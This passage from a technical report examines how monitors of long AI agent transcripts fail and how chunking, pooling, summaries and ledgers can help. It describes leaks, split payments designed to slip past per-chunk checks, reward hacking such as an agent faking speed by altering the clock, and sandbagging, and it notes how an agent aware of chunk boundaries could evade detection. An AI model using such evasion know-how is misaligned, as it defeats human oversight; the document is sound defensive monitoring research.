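Xu drew the right and wrong values at random from the same small pool, so a session with a leak looks exactly like one without. No monitor can do better than chance from one such transcript. The argument is short. Let P₀ be the distribution of harmless transcripts, P₁ the distribution of transcripts with a leak, and A the set of transcripts that the monitor approves. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmless sessions approved and the share of leaks blocked, is

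½ · [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½ · [P₀(A) − P₁(A)] ≤ ½ + ½ · TV(P₀, P₁)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of transcripts. Here it is 0, so no monitor, however capable, can be expected to exceed 50% accuracy. Measured accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% as the sessions grew from 2 turns to 64. A monitor may therefore lack the evidence it needs even after reading a whole transcript, because some violations can be detected only by comparing two runs.

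To make the task solvable, Xu ran the request a second time with the other customer's data changed. The monitor received both runs and a rule to block the session if the stated value differed. Across seven models, balanced accuracy averaged 90.0% on single-turn sessions and 86.3% on 16-turn sessions. Without the rule, the averages were 65.8% and 55.9%.

The effect of session length varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. As sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, five of the seven models stayed flat or improved by up to 9 points. The other two, Mistral Small 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 72B, lost up to 39 points. They were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop.

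All seven models are old, and the two that collapsed are much smaller than the ones a large company would use. A session of 64 synthetic turns is also far shorter than the transcripts in *Classifier Context Rot*. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about where a current frontier model would start to fail. But it suggests that a designer who switches monitor models needs to repeat the long-transcript tests, even if both models score the same on short ones.

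Monitors can also miss evidence in short transcripts. In another of Xu's tests, some leaks were visible in the transcript, as when the assistant gave a blood type as a delivery address. Nine models averaged only 60.9% on these, although the exchanges were two lines long and a 20-line program got every one right. Instructing seven models to check whether the value was of the right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. In version B, a monitor might likewise have all three payments in its context but not add them up.

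An operator may not notice when a monitor starts to fail in this way. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which models tracked a changing state over 100 turns. With the full history in context, accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns, but the answers stayed almost as coherent as before and their stability rose. These models were reading their own earlier replies, which a monitor doesn't do. Still, clear writing and agreement between two runs are weak reasons to trust a verdict on a long transcript.

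### Finding the responsible step

If the monitor only flags a 600,000-token transcript, the reviewer still has a lot to read, so the monitor should also identify where the problem is. Most evidence on locating problems in transcripts comes from agents that failed at their tasks, and very little concerns deliberate misbehaviour.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same trajectory with the mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The decisive error is then the smallest t for which

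Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

The Who&When dataset has 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases before they discussed them. So some of the cases a monitor gets wrong are ones that people also found hard.

One study compared three ways for a model to find an error in a log. In all-at-once reading, the model gets the whole log in one call and names the agent and step responsible. In step-by-step reading, it reads forward from the start and stops at the first step it labels a mistake. In binary search, it reads the whole log, labels one half as containing the error, and repeats this on that half until one step is left. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right only 14.2%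 of the time.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran all three on the same failures with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The table shows the results averaged over the three models.

| Reading method | Exact step | Within 1 step | Within 3 steps | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 16% | 47% | 67% | 62% |
| Step-by-step | 24% | 42% | 60% | 45% |
| Binary search | 35% | 47% | 63% | 60% |

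Reading the whole transcript at once is the worst method for identifying the exact step where an error occurred, but the best for getting within three steps of it. In about 30% of the logs, its answer was off by exactly one step. The model seems to find the right place but name a neighbouring step, perhaps because it miscounts or picks the result of the error instead of its cause. This matters little if a person will read a few steps on either side, but a system that automatically undoes the named step would undo the wrong one.

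Step-by-step reading is the worst method for identifying the agent at fault. It stops at the first mistake it finds, and agents make many mistakes that don't matter, so its errors may be another form of the accumulating false alarms described in the previous section.

Binary search would need nine rounds for a 300-step transcript. If each choice were right 95% of the time, all nine would be right only 63% of the time, and the method can't recover from a wrong choice. The first call also reads the entire transcript, so any weakness on long inputs affects the choice that matters most.

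The ranking doesn't hold everywhere. How the model reads a log hardly matters when the log is short and the error was planted. On 300 text logs from Who&When Pro, a newer dataset whose makers inject errors into agent runs, the three methods found the exact step 70%, 69% and 68% of the time. These logs are much shorter than those in the original set. Deng and colleagues treat 6 to 8 steps as an intermediate length in Who&When Pro, compared with 11 to 32 in the original.

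The paper's own method, DeFA, identifies which earlier results each step used. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and gives these findings to a final model call that names the decisive error. With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact step in 52.7% of the original failures, compared with 43.5% for the best of seven other methods. It needed almost nine model calls per log.

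DeFA normally divides a long log into segments. When Deng and colleagues made it treat each log as one piece, exact accuracy fell to 44.6%, which is further evidence against reading everything at once. When they kept the segments and the same candidate steps but hid the links between steps from the final call, accuracy fell to 40.2%, so the model needed those links as well as the contents of the steps. Accuracy also dropped with length, to only 17.2% on logs of 33 to 130 steps, though DeFA still beat every other method on them. The example run is more than twice as long as the longest of these logs.

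Deliberate misbehaviour makes the problem harder to define. In version A, the agent does everything the user asked and also leaks the data. The task succeeded, so Z(τ) = 0 and there is no decisive error to find. In version B, no single payment is the violation. Binary search would do especially badly because the first half of the run contains two payments that total $8,000 and the second half contains one of $4,000. Whichever half the monitor chose, it would no longer see all three payments together. It would be better to ask the monitor to list every step its verdict depends on, so that the reviewer could check whether those steps support it.

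Monitors also struggle to locate harm when they are looking for misuse. When Pramod and colleagues prompted monitors to judge the agent's current action in the split-request attacks described earlier, the first flag fell between commitment and execution in only 33% to 50% of the harmful trajectories. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends keeping humans in control of assigning causes. At these accuracy levels, a reviewer can reasonably start reading at the step a monitor identifies, but the monitor's answer isn't reliable enough for deciding which step to undo.

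## Splitting the transcript into independent chunks

A monitor that misses things in a 600,000-token transcript may still read 40,000 tokens well. The designer can therefore split the transcript into chunks of consecutive steps and have the monitor score each chunk in a separate, independent call. The highest chunk score becomes the transcript's score, so if there is an alarm, the reviewer knows which chunk to read first.

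With 20 steps per chunk, the example run makes 15 chunks of 40,000 tokens each. The upload in version A is the last step of chunk 7 (steps 121 to 140), so the monitor has to find it among 20 steps instead of 300. If the agent packed the data into a blandly named file at step 138, that step is in the same chunk.

Some evidence suggests that models identify harmful content more accurately in shorter inputs. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) kept the number of harmful sentences in a text fixed and added more and more harmless ones. As the text grew, models found fewer of the harmful sentences, and a larger share of the sentences they flagged were harmless.

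### Where to cut and what to repeat

Cuts should fall between steps, so that each action stays with its result. Otherwise one chunk ends with a command whose result is missing, and the next begins with output from an unknown command. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), from the CodeArts Model Team, once a chunk reaches a minimum length, it ends at the next safe point, such as just after a tool result or when a new user message arrives. If no safe point comes before the maximum length, the chunk ends at that length.

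The CodeArts team uses this rule to select training data. Its scaffold also carries a memory from one chunk to the next, but the rule works without the memory. The rule uses a message count, but a token count would suit a monitor better, since one tool result can be longer than ten ordinary steps. If a single result is too long for a chunk, a designer can split it and repeat the command at the top of the second part.

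The designer also has to repeat the user's instructions in each call. Similarly, *KLong* (2026) describes a training method that splits long agent runs into overlapping pieces and puts the task specification at the start of each one.

The opening instructions don't always give the monitor enough context. If the user approves an upload at step 90 and the agent carries it out at step 140, chunk 7 contains the upload but not the approval, and the monitor will probably raise a false alarm. Repeating all the user's messages in each call prevents this and adds few tokens. If the messages total 3,000 tokens, repeating them in 15 calls adds 45,000, or 7.5% of the transcript's length.

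### Maximum, mean or the top few

A monitor can combine chunk scores by taking the highest score, the mean of all the scores, or the mean of the three highest. The table compares these methods using made-up scores for four runs of 15 chunks each.

| Run | Chunk scores | Maximum | Top-three mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leak | 1 2 1 1 2 1 9 1 2 1 1 1 2 1 1 | 9 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Three attempts to open a forbidden file | 1 1 6 2 1 1 6 1 2 1 1 6 1 1 2 | 6 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
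| Harmless, with one mistaken high score | 1 2 1 1 1 7 1 1 2 1 1 1 2 1 1 | 7 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Harmless security work | 3 2 3 4 2 3 3 2 4 3 3 2 3 4 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

The mean ranks the harmless security work above both bad runs. This gets worse as transcripts grow. If one of K chunks scores h and the rest score b, the mean is

b + (h − b) / K

With h = 9 and b = 1, the mean is 1.5 for 15 chunks and 1.1 for 60. The maximum is 9 in both cases, but any threshold on the maximum that catches all three attempts also flags the harmless run in which a chunk was mistakenly scored 7.

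Of the three methods, only the top-three mean separates the bad runs from the harmless ones here, and the margin is thin. The leak scores 4.3 because its 9 is averaged with two 2s, so security work with three scores of 5 would rank above it. Top-k averaging suits misbehaviour that the agent repeats, but the maximum is the safer default if a single harmful act is enough to matter. The maximum needs a threshold set on whole trajectories, because every extra chunk is another chance for a false alarm.

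Most of the evidence on pooling comes from activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) sought to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They replaced weighted averaging with a maximum so that a long harmless context wouldn't dilute a short harmful passage. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) looked for false statements in long answers, and max pooling had the highest AUC in all six of its conditions. On one model, its lead over mean pooling grew from 8.1 points with a 256-token limit to 12.1 with a 1,024-token limit. The prompts and the share of bad answers also differed between the two limits, so length may not explain all of that growth.

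A single high score may also be misleading. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes for chemical and biological weapons requests raised false alarms when a few technical terms appeared in harmless text. The paper's probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, and its training penalises uneven scores on harmless text. Together, these two changes improved recall by about 36% relative to strong earlier probes at a 1% false-positive rate.

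That result doesn't transfer directly to chunks. A window starts at every token, so eight neighbouring windows cover only 23 tokens, and a single harmful sentence can fill all eight places. A single leak raises the score of only one chunk, or a few if the chunks overlap.

A designer who uses existing software should check which rule it applies to combine results from the pieces. Meridian Labs (2026) added automatic splitting to Inspect Scout, its tool for scanning agent transcripts, in March. According to Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent*, the tool answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" if any piece gets a "yes", but it averages numeric scores unless the user chooses otherwise. With the default settings, a designer who asks for a suspicion score therefore gets averaging, the rule that is worst at finding a single leak. The tool also makes its pieces as long as the model's context window allows,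 so a model with a million-token window would get the example run in one piece unless the designer set a lower limit.

### What chunking caught in the MALT transcripts

The most direct test of chunking on agent transcripts uses MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset of 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, built it to test monitors that look for two behaviours that can spoil an evaluation. In reward hacking, an agent gets a high score by exploiting the task or its scoring, and in sandbagging, it deliberately performs below its ability.

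Reviewers checked 2,690 of the runs by hand and found misbehaviour or other labelled behaviour in 1,676. METR presumes that the 8,229 unchecked runs are harmless, with an estimated error rate of 6%. The dataset includes 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking, but its 1,505 sandbagging-like runs come from agents that METR instructed to behave that way. Those agents often mentioned the instruction in their reasoning, so METR had another model edit out the mentions.

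METR's own monitors read these transcripts in chunks, with the first five messages repeated in every call, and gave scores from 0 to 10. With thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate, roughly what METR's staff could review, the best ones caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. METR didn't run the same monitors on whole transcripts, so it's unclear whether chunking helped, but the missed cases show that it isn't enough by itself. In one run, the agent altered the clock so that its program seemed to run 1,000 times faster. The o4-mini monitor gave the run a 0 and praised the agent's legitimate optimisations.

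A small experiment posted on a forum in 2026 compared the two designs on 553 MALT transcripts of at most 150,000 tokens, 293 of them harmless and the rest labelled as sandbagging. GPT-4.1 mini scored each transcript from 0 to 100, first as a whole and then in chunks of 20 messages. In the chunked design, the highest chunk score became the transcript's score. The alarm threshold was 50. Each chunk covered about ten steps, because MALT counts an action and its result as separate messages.

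| What the agent did | Share of the whole-transcript monitor's misses that chunking caught |
|---|---|
| Left the task partly unsolved, supposedly to help the user learn | about 93% |
| Pretended to be a weaker model | about 86% |
| Refused the task | about 45% |
| Sabotaged the task | slight gain |
| Reasoned about features of the task that had no bearing on solving it | none |
| Gave up with resources left | none |

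These percentages are the share of the whole-transcript monitor's misses that the chunked monitor caught, not its overall recall. If the whole-transcript monitor missed 25 of 50 refusals, catching 45% of those misses would raise the total caught from 25 to about 36. The chunked monitor missed only one case that the whole-transcript monitor had caught. It raised no false alarms on 293 harmless transcripts, but with a sample of that size, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.3%.

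On transcripts of about 55,000 tokens, the whole-transcript monitor caught about half the refusals and almost none of the partial solutions. This is surprising because the model accepts a million tokens and passes OpenAI's test of finding a planted fact anywhere in them. One plausible explanation is that the evidence sat in a short stretch of the run and the rest of the transcript diluted it, but the experiment didn't measure where the evidence was.

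Length can't be the whole explanation, because chunking also helped on shorter transcripts, and both monitors caught refusals more often in longer transcripts than in shorter ones. The chunked monitor also had several chances to give a high score, while the whole-transcript monitor had only one. A fairer comparison would run the whole-transcript monitor as many times as there are chunks and take its highest score. If that recovered most of the same misses, the gain would have come from extra attempts rather than shorter inputs.

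Both designs missed all 53 cases of reasoning about the task and all 17 cases of giving up. They scored these cases close to 0, so a lower threshold would hardly have helped. In one of METR's examples of giving up, the agent stopped after using about half its token budget on a task that other models and people had shown to be possible. The transcript doesn't include that evidence, so the monitor can't see it whether it reads the transcript whole or in chunks. METR points out that reasoning about the task can be harmless, so a low score there isn't clearly an error.

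The experiment came from a 30-hour project. Most of the misbehaviour was prompted, and METR warns that its prompted examples are often obvious. GPT-4.1 mini is a weak monitor by current standards, and a stronger model's performance might drop less when it reads the whole transcript. The project also tried only one chunk size and one pooling rule. The results are a good reason to test chunking, but another monitor could gain much more or much less from it.

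### How often two linked steps share a chunk

Some misbehaviour can be recognised only by seeing two steps together, such as downloading a script and later running it. Suppose the second step comes d steps after the first. Chunks are w steps long, and a new one starts every s steps, so neighbouring chunks share w − s steps, or none if s = w.

Let the first step be step i. A chunk that starts at step c covers steps c to c + w − 1, so it contains both steps if

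i + d − w + 1 ≤ c ≤ i

This range contains w − d possible starting points. A chunk begins at one of every s steps, so if the pair is equally likely to fall anywhere relative to the boundaries, the chance that some chunk contains both steps is

P = min(1, (w − d) / s) for d < w, and P = 0 for d ≥ w

The formula ignores small effects at the ends of the transcript. For d = 12 and w = 20, chunks without overlap give a chance of 8/20, or 40%. With half overlap, s is 10 and the chance rises to 80%. Starting a chunk every 8 steps raises it to 100%. The chance is an upper limit on the share of such pairs that the monitor can detect by connecting the two steps, since it may receive both steps in the same chunk and still miss the link.

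When more than two steps are involved, d is the distance from the first to the last. In version B, d is 180, so P is zero for any chunk of 180 steps or fewer. With 20-step chunks, the payments at steps 60, 150 and 240 fall in chunks 3, 8 and 12, and overlapping the chunks would not put them in the same one.

Each of those chunks contains one payment of $4,000. If the payment record shows the supplier and the amount but not the size of the invoice, the same chunk could come from a harmless run that pays a $4,000 bill, and the monitor has no basis for scoring the two differently. It could then flag version B only by also flagging ordinary payments. Another pooling rule wouldn't help, because a harmless run that pays three separate $4,000 invoices would produce the same scores.

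If the chunks were longer, say 200 steps with a new one starting every 20, at least one would contain all three payments. But the monitor would have to read six chunks of 400,000 tokens each, 2.4 million in total, and each call would be long enough to bring back the problems of single-pass reading. Passing notes from one chunk to the next is a more practical fix for version B.

### Choosing the chunk length and overlap

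The designer can choose the chunk length and overlap based on the kind of misbehaviour the monitor has to find. If one command does all the harm, as in version A, overlap matters little, and the chunks can be short enough for the monitor to read reliably. A few shared steps are still useful in case the command depends on something just before it.

For misbehaviour that takes several steps, the designer needs an estimate of the longest distance to cover, D. Every pair up to D steps apart is certain to share a chunk if neighbouring chunks overlap by at least D steps, so that s ≤ w − D. For D = 12, several chunk lengths meet this condition on the 300-step example:

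| Chunk length | New chunk every | Calls | Tokens read, without repeated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 8 steps | 36 | 1.44 million |
| 50 steps | 38 steps | 8 | 768,000 |
| 100 steps | 88 steps | 4 | 672,000 |

Longer chunks give the same coverage with fewer tokens and fewer chances for a false alarm, so a sensible choice is the longest chunk that fits within the monitor's effective context length. For a monitor that reads reliably up to 100,000 tokens, that would be 50 steps.

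Published experiments give little guidance on exactly how long each chunk should be. In *StepShield* (2026), a language-model judge caught 58% of misbehaving runs when it read only the current step, 62% when it also read the previous five steps, and 60% when it read all earlier steps. These differences are small, and none of the runs was longer than 20 steps. *Traj-CoA* (2025) predicted lung cancer risk from 80,000 tokens of medical records and tried chunks of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Chunks of 8,000 tokens worked best, but the system passed a summary from each chunk to the next. The shortest chunks may have done badly because details were lost over 40 summaries, which can't happen when each chunk is read independently.

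Overlap also helps the monitor catch misbehaviour in a single step. When each chunk overlaps the next by half, nearly every step appears in two chunks, so a command in the middle of one, where monitors are most likely to miss it, is near the edge of another. The second reading makes the monitor more likely to notice the command, but also more likely to flag harmless work by mistake.

If chunks don't overlap, an agent that knows where the cuts fall can evade the monitor by splitting related actions across two chunks. With 20-step chunks, for example, it could download a script at step 20 and run it at step 21, and no chunk would contain both actions. The designer can make this much harder by choosing the first cut at random for each transcript. Two consecutive steps would then fall in the same chunk 95% of the time, or every time if the chunks overlapped by even one step.

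## Carrying evidence forward with summaries and ledgers

The three payments in version B fall in chunks 3, 8 and 12, so the designer must pass a record of the earlier payments to a call that can connect them. A running summary, hierarchical summarisation and a ledger all do this, but they differ in how often a model rewrites the record before another call judges it.

### Three procedures, step by step

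In the steps below, u is the user's instructions and C_1 to C_K are the chunks in order.

A running summary is a short text that the monitor rewrites after each chunk and passes to the next call:

```
m_0 = empty
for k = 1 to K:
    s_k, m_k = monitor(u, m_(k-1), C_k)
trajectory score = highest of s_1, ..., s_K
```

Each call receives the instructions, one full chunk, and whatever the latest summary (m) contains about earlier steps. In version B, the call that reads chunk 8 can compare the second payment with a note of the first, which gives it a reason to record a routine $4,000 payment. But no later call rereads chunk 3, so if any call drops the first payment from the summary, the calls after it have no record of that payment.

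Hierarchical summarisation summarises the chunks separately and then judges the summaries together:

```
for k = 1 to K:
    h_k = summarise(u, C_k)
trajectory score = judge(u, h_1, ..., h_K)
```

Each summarising call receives the instructions and one chunk. The judge receives the instructions and all the summaries, but none of the original steps. A poor summary of chunk 3 doesn't affect the other 14. However, the input for chunk 3 doesn't include the two later payments, and summaries tend to leave out a single payment within the limit. For a run still in progress, the designer can call the judge again after each new chunk, which adds little reading if the summaries are short.

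A ledger replaces the free-form summaries with a structured list of facts:

```
L = empty list
for k = 1 to K:
    add the rows from extract(fields, C_k) to L
trajectory score = judge(u, L)
```

For version B, the designer might ask for every payment, with its invoice number and any approval. The judge would then read something like this:

| Step | Payee | Invoice | Amount | Manager's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
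| 60 | Supplier X | 118 | $4,000 | none found |
| 95 | Supplier Y | 121 | $2,300 | none found |
| 150 | Supplier X | 118 | $4,000 | none found |
| 240 | Supplier X | 118 | $4,000 | none found |

Ordinary code adds the rows to the list, so no model rewrites them and the entry for step 60 reaches the judge unchanged. Code can also total the payments for each invoice. But if the agent's payment commands don't include the invoice number, that column stays empty and the judge can't distinguish a split invoice from three separate ones. The judge also receives no information about anything the fields don't cover, such as the upload in version A.

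The operator still has the transcript, so if every summary and ledger row includes step numbers, the judge or a reviewer can check the original. Step numbers don't help with a fact that the summaries and ledger left out, because nobody knows to look for it.

### The chance that all three payments reach one call

Suppose that each fact survives each rewriting with probability 0.95. With a running summary and 20-step chunks, the call on chunk 12 reads the third payment directly and relies on the summary from chunk 11 for the other two. The first payment has to survive the writes after chunks 3 to 11, which is nine writes. The second has to survive the writes after chunks 8 to 11, which is four. The chance that both reach the call on chunk 12 is

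0.95⁹ × 0.95⁴ = 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51

With separate summaries, each payment has to survive only one write, so the chance that all three reach the judge is

0.95³ ≈ 0.86

A ledger has the same chance if each extraction is also 95% reliable. A running summary does much worse if the monitor scores only the last summary. The details of the three payments then have to survive 13, 8 and 4 writes, and the chance falls to 0.95²⁵, or 28%.

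| Survival per write | Running summary, scored at every chunk | Running summary, scored only at the end | Separate summaries or ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88% | 78% | 97% |
| 95% | 51% | 28% | 86% |
| 90% | 25% | 7% | 73% |
| 80% | 5% | 0.4% | 51% |

These are upper limits on recall, since the monitor still has to add up the payments.

Longer chunks mean fewer rewrites. With 50-step chunks, the two earlier payments have to survive summarization a total of five times instead of 13, and the chance rises to 77%. With 100-step chunks it is 86%, the same as for separate summaries. These figures assume that a fact is as likely to survive when 200,000 tokens are summarized at once as when 40,000 are, which is doubtful.

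All of these figures assume that a fact's survival in one write doesn't depend on whether it survived earlier writes or on what happened to the other payments. Real summaries probably break this assumption in ways that help the running summary, because a fact already in the summary is easier to copy than one buried in 20 steps of tool output. If the first write keeps a payment 95% of the time and later writes keep it 99% of the time, the running summary's chance of keeping both payments is 0.95² × 0.99¹¹, or 81%. If later writes never lost anything, the chance would be 90%, which is higher than for separate summaries because the running summary has only two payments to preserve.

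A summariser also tends to keep all three payments or drop all three, depending on whether it treats payments as routine. In the extreme case, where the summariser always keeps payments in 95% of runs and never does in the other 5%, both designs succeed 95% of the time. The calculation is therefore a good reason to avoid needless rewriting, but it can't show which design is better for a particular model and prompt.

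### Summaries lose more than 5%

The best evidence on whether details survive summarisation comes from agents that summarise their own history when their context window fills up, a process called compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put a side constraint, such as an instruction not to delete emails without confirmation, into histories of about 100,000 tokens and checked whether the constraint was still present after compaction. The methods tested kept only 17% of these constraints on average. GPT-5.4-mini did best overall, on longer histories of 220,000 tokens, but its retention rate ranged from 98% in one setting to 6.7% in another.

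In one set of tool-using sessions, about 90% of the constraints survived when the history was only 10,000 tokens long, and the rate fell substantially as the history grew. The summaries stayed about the same length, so longer histories were also compressed more heavily. The 40,000-token chunks in the example fall between these lengths, so 0.95 seems too high for an ordinary summary.

A monitor may do better because its prompt can target evidence of misconduct, whereas compaction prompts target what the agent needs to continue its task. But a prompt aimed specifically at constraints still kept fewer than 40% of them in the chat histories. A separate call that extracted the constraints into a list, which the software attached unchanged to the summary, kept more than 90% in all three main test settings. This list is a small ledger, and its success is good evidence for storing important facts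 separately from the text that a model rewrites.

In a test with 100 email sessions, an agent that had been told not to act without permission deleted nothing before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. A monitor that relies on a running summary could lose the same instruction and then fail to flag the deletions. Including the user's messages word for word in every call to the monitor avoids this.

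Version B is also difficult because its evidence consists of numbers. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that compression discards exact values, edge cases and exceptions first and keeps the general pattern. A summary of the example run might accurately report that the agent paid several supplier invoices and kept every payment within its limit. A judge who read only that summary would have no reason to raise an alarm.

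A designer can measure whether constraints survive compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes an audit in which people confirm a list of constraints still in force at compaction. Claude Sonnet 5 then marks each one as preserved, dropped or contradicted in the summary and gives a quotation as evidence. A constraint counts as preserved if a reader of the summary would still follow it, even if the wording has changed.

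The same audit would work on a monitor's summaries, with payments, approvals and file transfers in place of constraints. Running it after each of nine successive writes would show how the survival rate of these facts changes, so the designer wouldn't have to assume that losses are independent across writes. The audit should count contradictions separately from omissions, because a summary that omits a payment leaves the judge without evidence, while one that wrongly records a manager's approval of the payment gives the judge a reason to clear the agent.

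### Leaving out tool results instead of rewriting them

A transcript can also be shortened by deleting parts of it, without a summarising model. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches for shortening agents' own context as they worked on 500 real software problems. The deletion method, called observation masking, replaced every tool result older than the last ten turns with a short placeholder but kept all of the agent's reasoning and actions. In the summary method, a model condensed 21 turns at a time into a running summary and left the last ten turns intact.

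Masking did about as well as summarising. Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 54.8% of the problems with masking and 53.8% with summaries, and both methods roughly halved its costs. Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode solved 36.4% with masking and 31.4% with summaries, both below the 40.4% it solved with the unshortened history. Summaries also made some runs longer. Without thinking, Gemini averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries obscure the signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop. A monitor's summary might obscure signs of misconduct in the same way, but the study didn't test monitors.

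An agent and a monitor also need different things from an old transcript. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that recent context is often enough for a software agent, but a monitor of version B needs to connect the third payment to one made 180 steps earlier. Masking would still preserve the payments because it keeps all actions, however old. In Lindenbauer and colleagues' preliminary experiments, tool results made up about 84% of an average turn. If the example run had the same proportion, removing all of its tool results would reduce it from 600,000 tokens to 96,000. The monitor could then read all three payment commands in one call, exactly as the agent wrote them.

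Masking hides any evidence that appeared only in a masked result. In the example, the monitor might miss the violation if it can't see the email with the $12,000 invoice, or raise a false alarm if it can't see a manager's reply approving it. The monitor in Claude Code already works without tool results, and it caught overeager actions better that way. A designer could therefore try masking, which takes only a few lines of code, before building anything with summaries, especially if the agent's commands contain most of the evidence. The window for recent results needs tuning, though. On a second agent framework, the ten-turn window performed badly, and masking matched summaries only after the researchers adjusted the window.

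### Hierarchical summarisation at Anthropic

Anthropic began using hierarchical summarisation for monitoring after October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) explains why classifiers that check one interaction at a time weren't enough. A request to click a button on a website could be part of ordinary software testing or one of thousands of clicks in a scheme to defraud advertisers, and the harm is visible only in the pattern of requests.

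The system works in two stages. In the first, a model reads one interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and compresses it to a few hundred tokens. The summary has fixed sections for the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used. Anthropic keeps the exact prompt secret to make attacks on the summariser harder. In the second, a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks down the types of use, analyses possible harms, and cites representative interactions. It also assigns a harm tier, which determines whether a person reviews the case.

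Reviewers start with the report. If it suggests a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample is useful because a model that has misread the pattern could cite only the interactions that fit its mistake.

Anthropic's staff compared interaction summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether harm had occurred. They judged each interaction by itself and counted a "mostly" complete summary as good enough, so leaving out one $4,000 payment would probably be a minor omission. The 98% figure is therefore unsuitable for the version B calculation, where it would give all three payments a 94% chance of reaching the judge. Sumers and colleagues report that the second-stage summaries were highly reliable, but they give no recall or false-positive rate for the whole system.

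Anthropic's design combines many interactions by one user, while a trajectory monitor combines chunks of one run. The structure is the same, but the designer of a trajectory monitor has to decide how much to compress. At 300 tokens per chunk, the judge in the example would read only 4,500 tokens, but each summary would have to describe 20 steps in about 200 words. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adapts Anthropic's design to study how agents change during training, compresses much less at first. It reduces trajectories of about 50,000 tokens to about 10,000, then condenses 36 of these summaries at a time into another 10,000 tokens. With the initial fivefold compression, the 15 chunk summaries in the example would total 120,000 tokens, long enough for the judge itself to start missing things.

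A later benchmark, *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), tested hierarchical summarisation for detecting misuse. Agents attempted 52 malicious tasks, such as disabling a firewall or replacing a system command with a trojan. Monitors that judged each step typically detected 65% to 85% of them. Hierarchical summarisation raised detection for both monitors tested with it, and by more for Claude 4 Sonnet than for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

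That result is encouraging but hard to interpret. The detection rate covers only malicious tasks, so a method that only made the monitor more suspicious would also raise it. Most of the runs finished within 8 to 10 steps, and the whole record would have fitted easily into one call, so the test can't show whether summaries preserve evidence from hundreds of steps.

### Adding a memory to separate summaries

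A designer can combine the first two procedures by passing a memory from chunk to chunk and also saving a separate summary of each. STITCH, the method behind *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, works this way. Its chunk rule appeared in the previous section. For each chunk, a model receives the steps and the memory from the chunk before:

(S_k, m_k) = f(C_k, m_(k−1))

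S_k is a set of short summaries, one for each piece of work in the chunk. Each summary includes the numbers of the first and last steps of that work and a quality score from 1 to 10. The memory m_k goes only to the next chunk. A final call reads all the summaries and scores, but not the memory, and assesses the run as a whole, including whether the agent got stuck in loops.

In a monitor, this would give two chances to catch version B. The call on chunk 12 would have a 51% chance of finding the earlier payments in its memory, and the final call would have an 86% chance of finding all three payments in the summaries. If the two failed independently, at least one would succeed 93% of the time. But the same calls write both the memory and the summaries, so both will tend to lose the same facts, and the real figure would be closer to 86%.

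STITCH scores the quality of an agent's work, not how suspicious the work is. A 30-billion-parameter model solved 43.4% of a set of software problems after training on data STITCH selected, compared with 34.4% after training on data selected by a simpler method. STITCH also applies a statistical filter before it reads anything, so we can't credit this gain to the memory.

In *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that sequential, hierarchical and hybrid designs improved on a single pass but lost much of their recall when the false-positive rate was kept very low. Their best results came from combining a global reading of the trajectory with scores for individual segments.

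### The ledger experiment

The most direct test of a ledger is in *Paranoid Monitors*, a workshop paper from Carnegie Mellon University. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) simulated a task in which an agent reads a woman's emails, works out what she owes her friends, and pays them. They lengthened the transcripts with harmless email and file searches and sorted them into six length groups, from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000. They placed the violation at the beginning, middle or end, with 20 trajectories for each combination of length and position.

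The experiment covers four kinds of violation:

| Type | What the agent should do | What it does |
|---|---|---|
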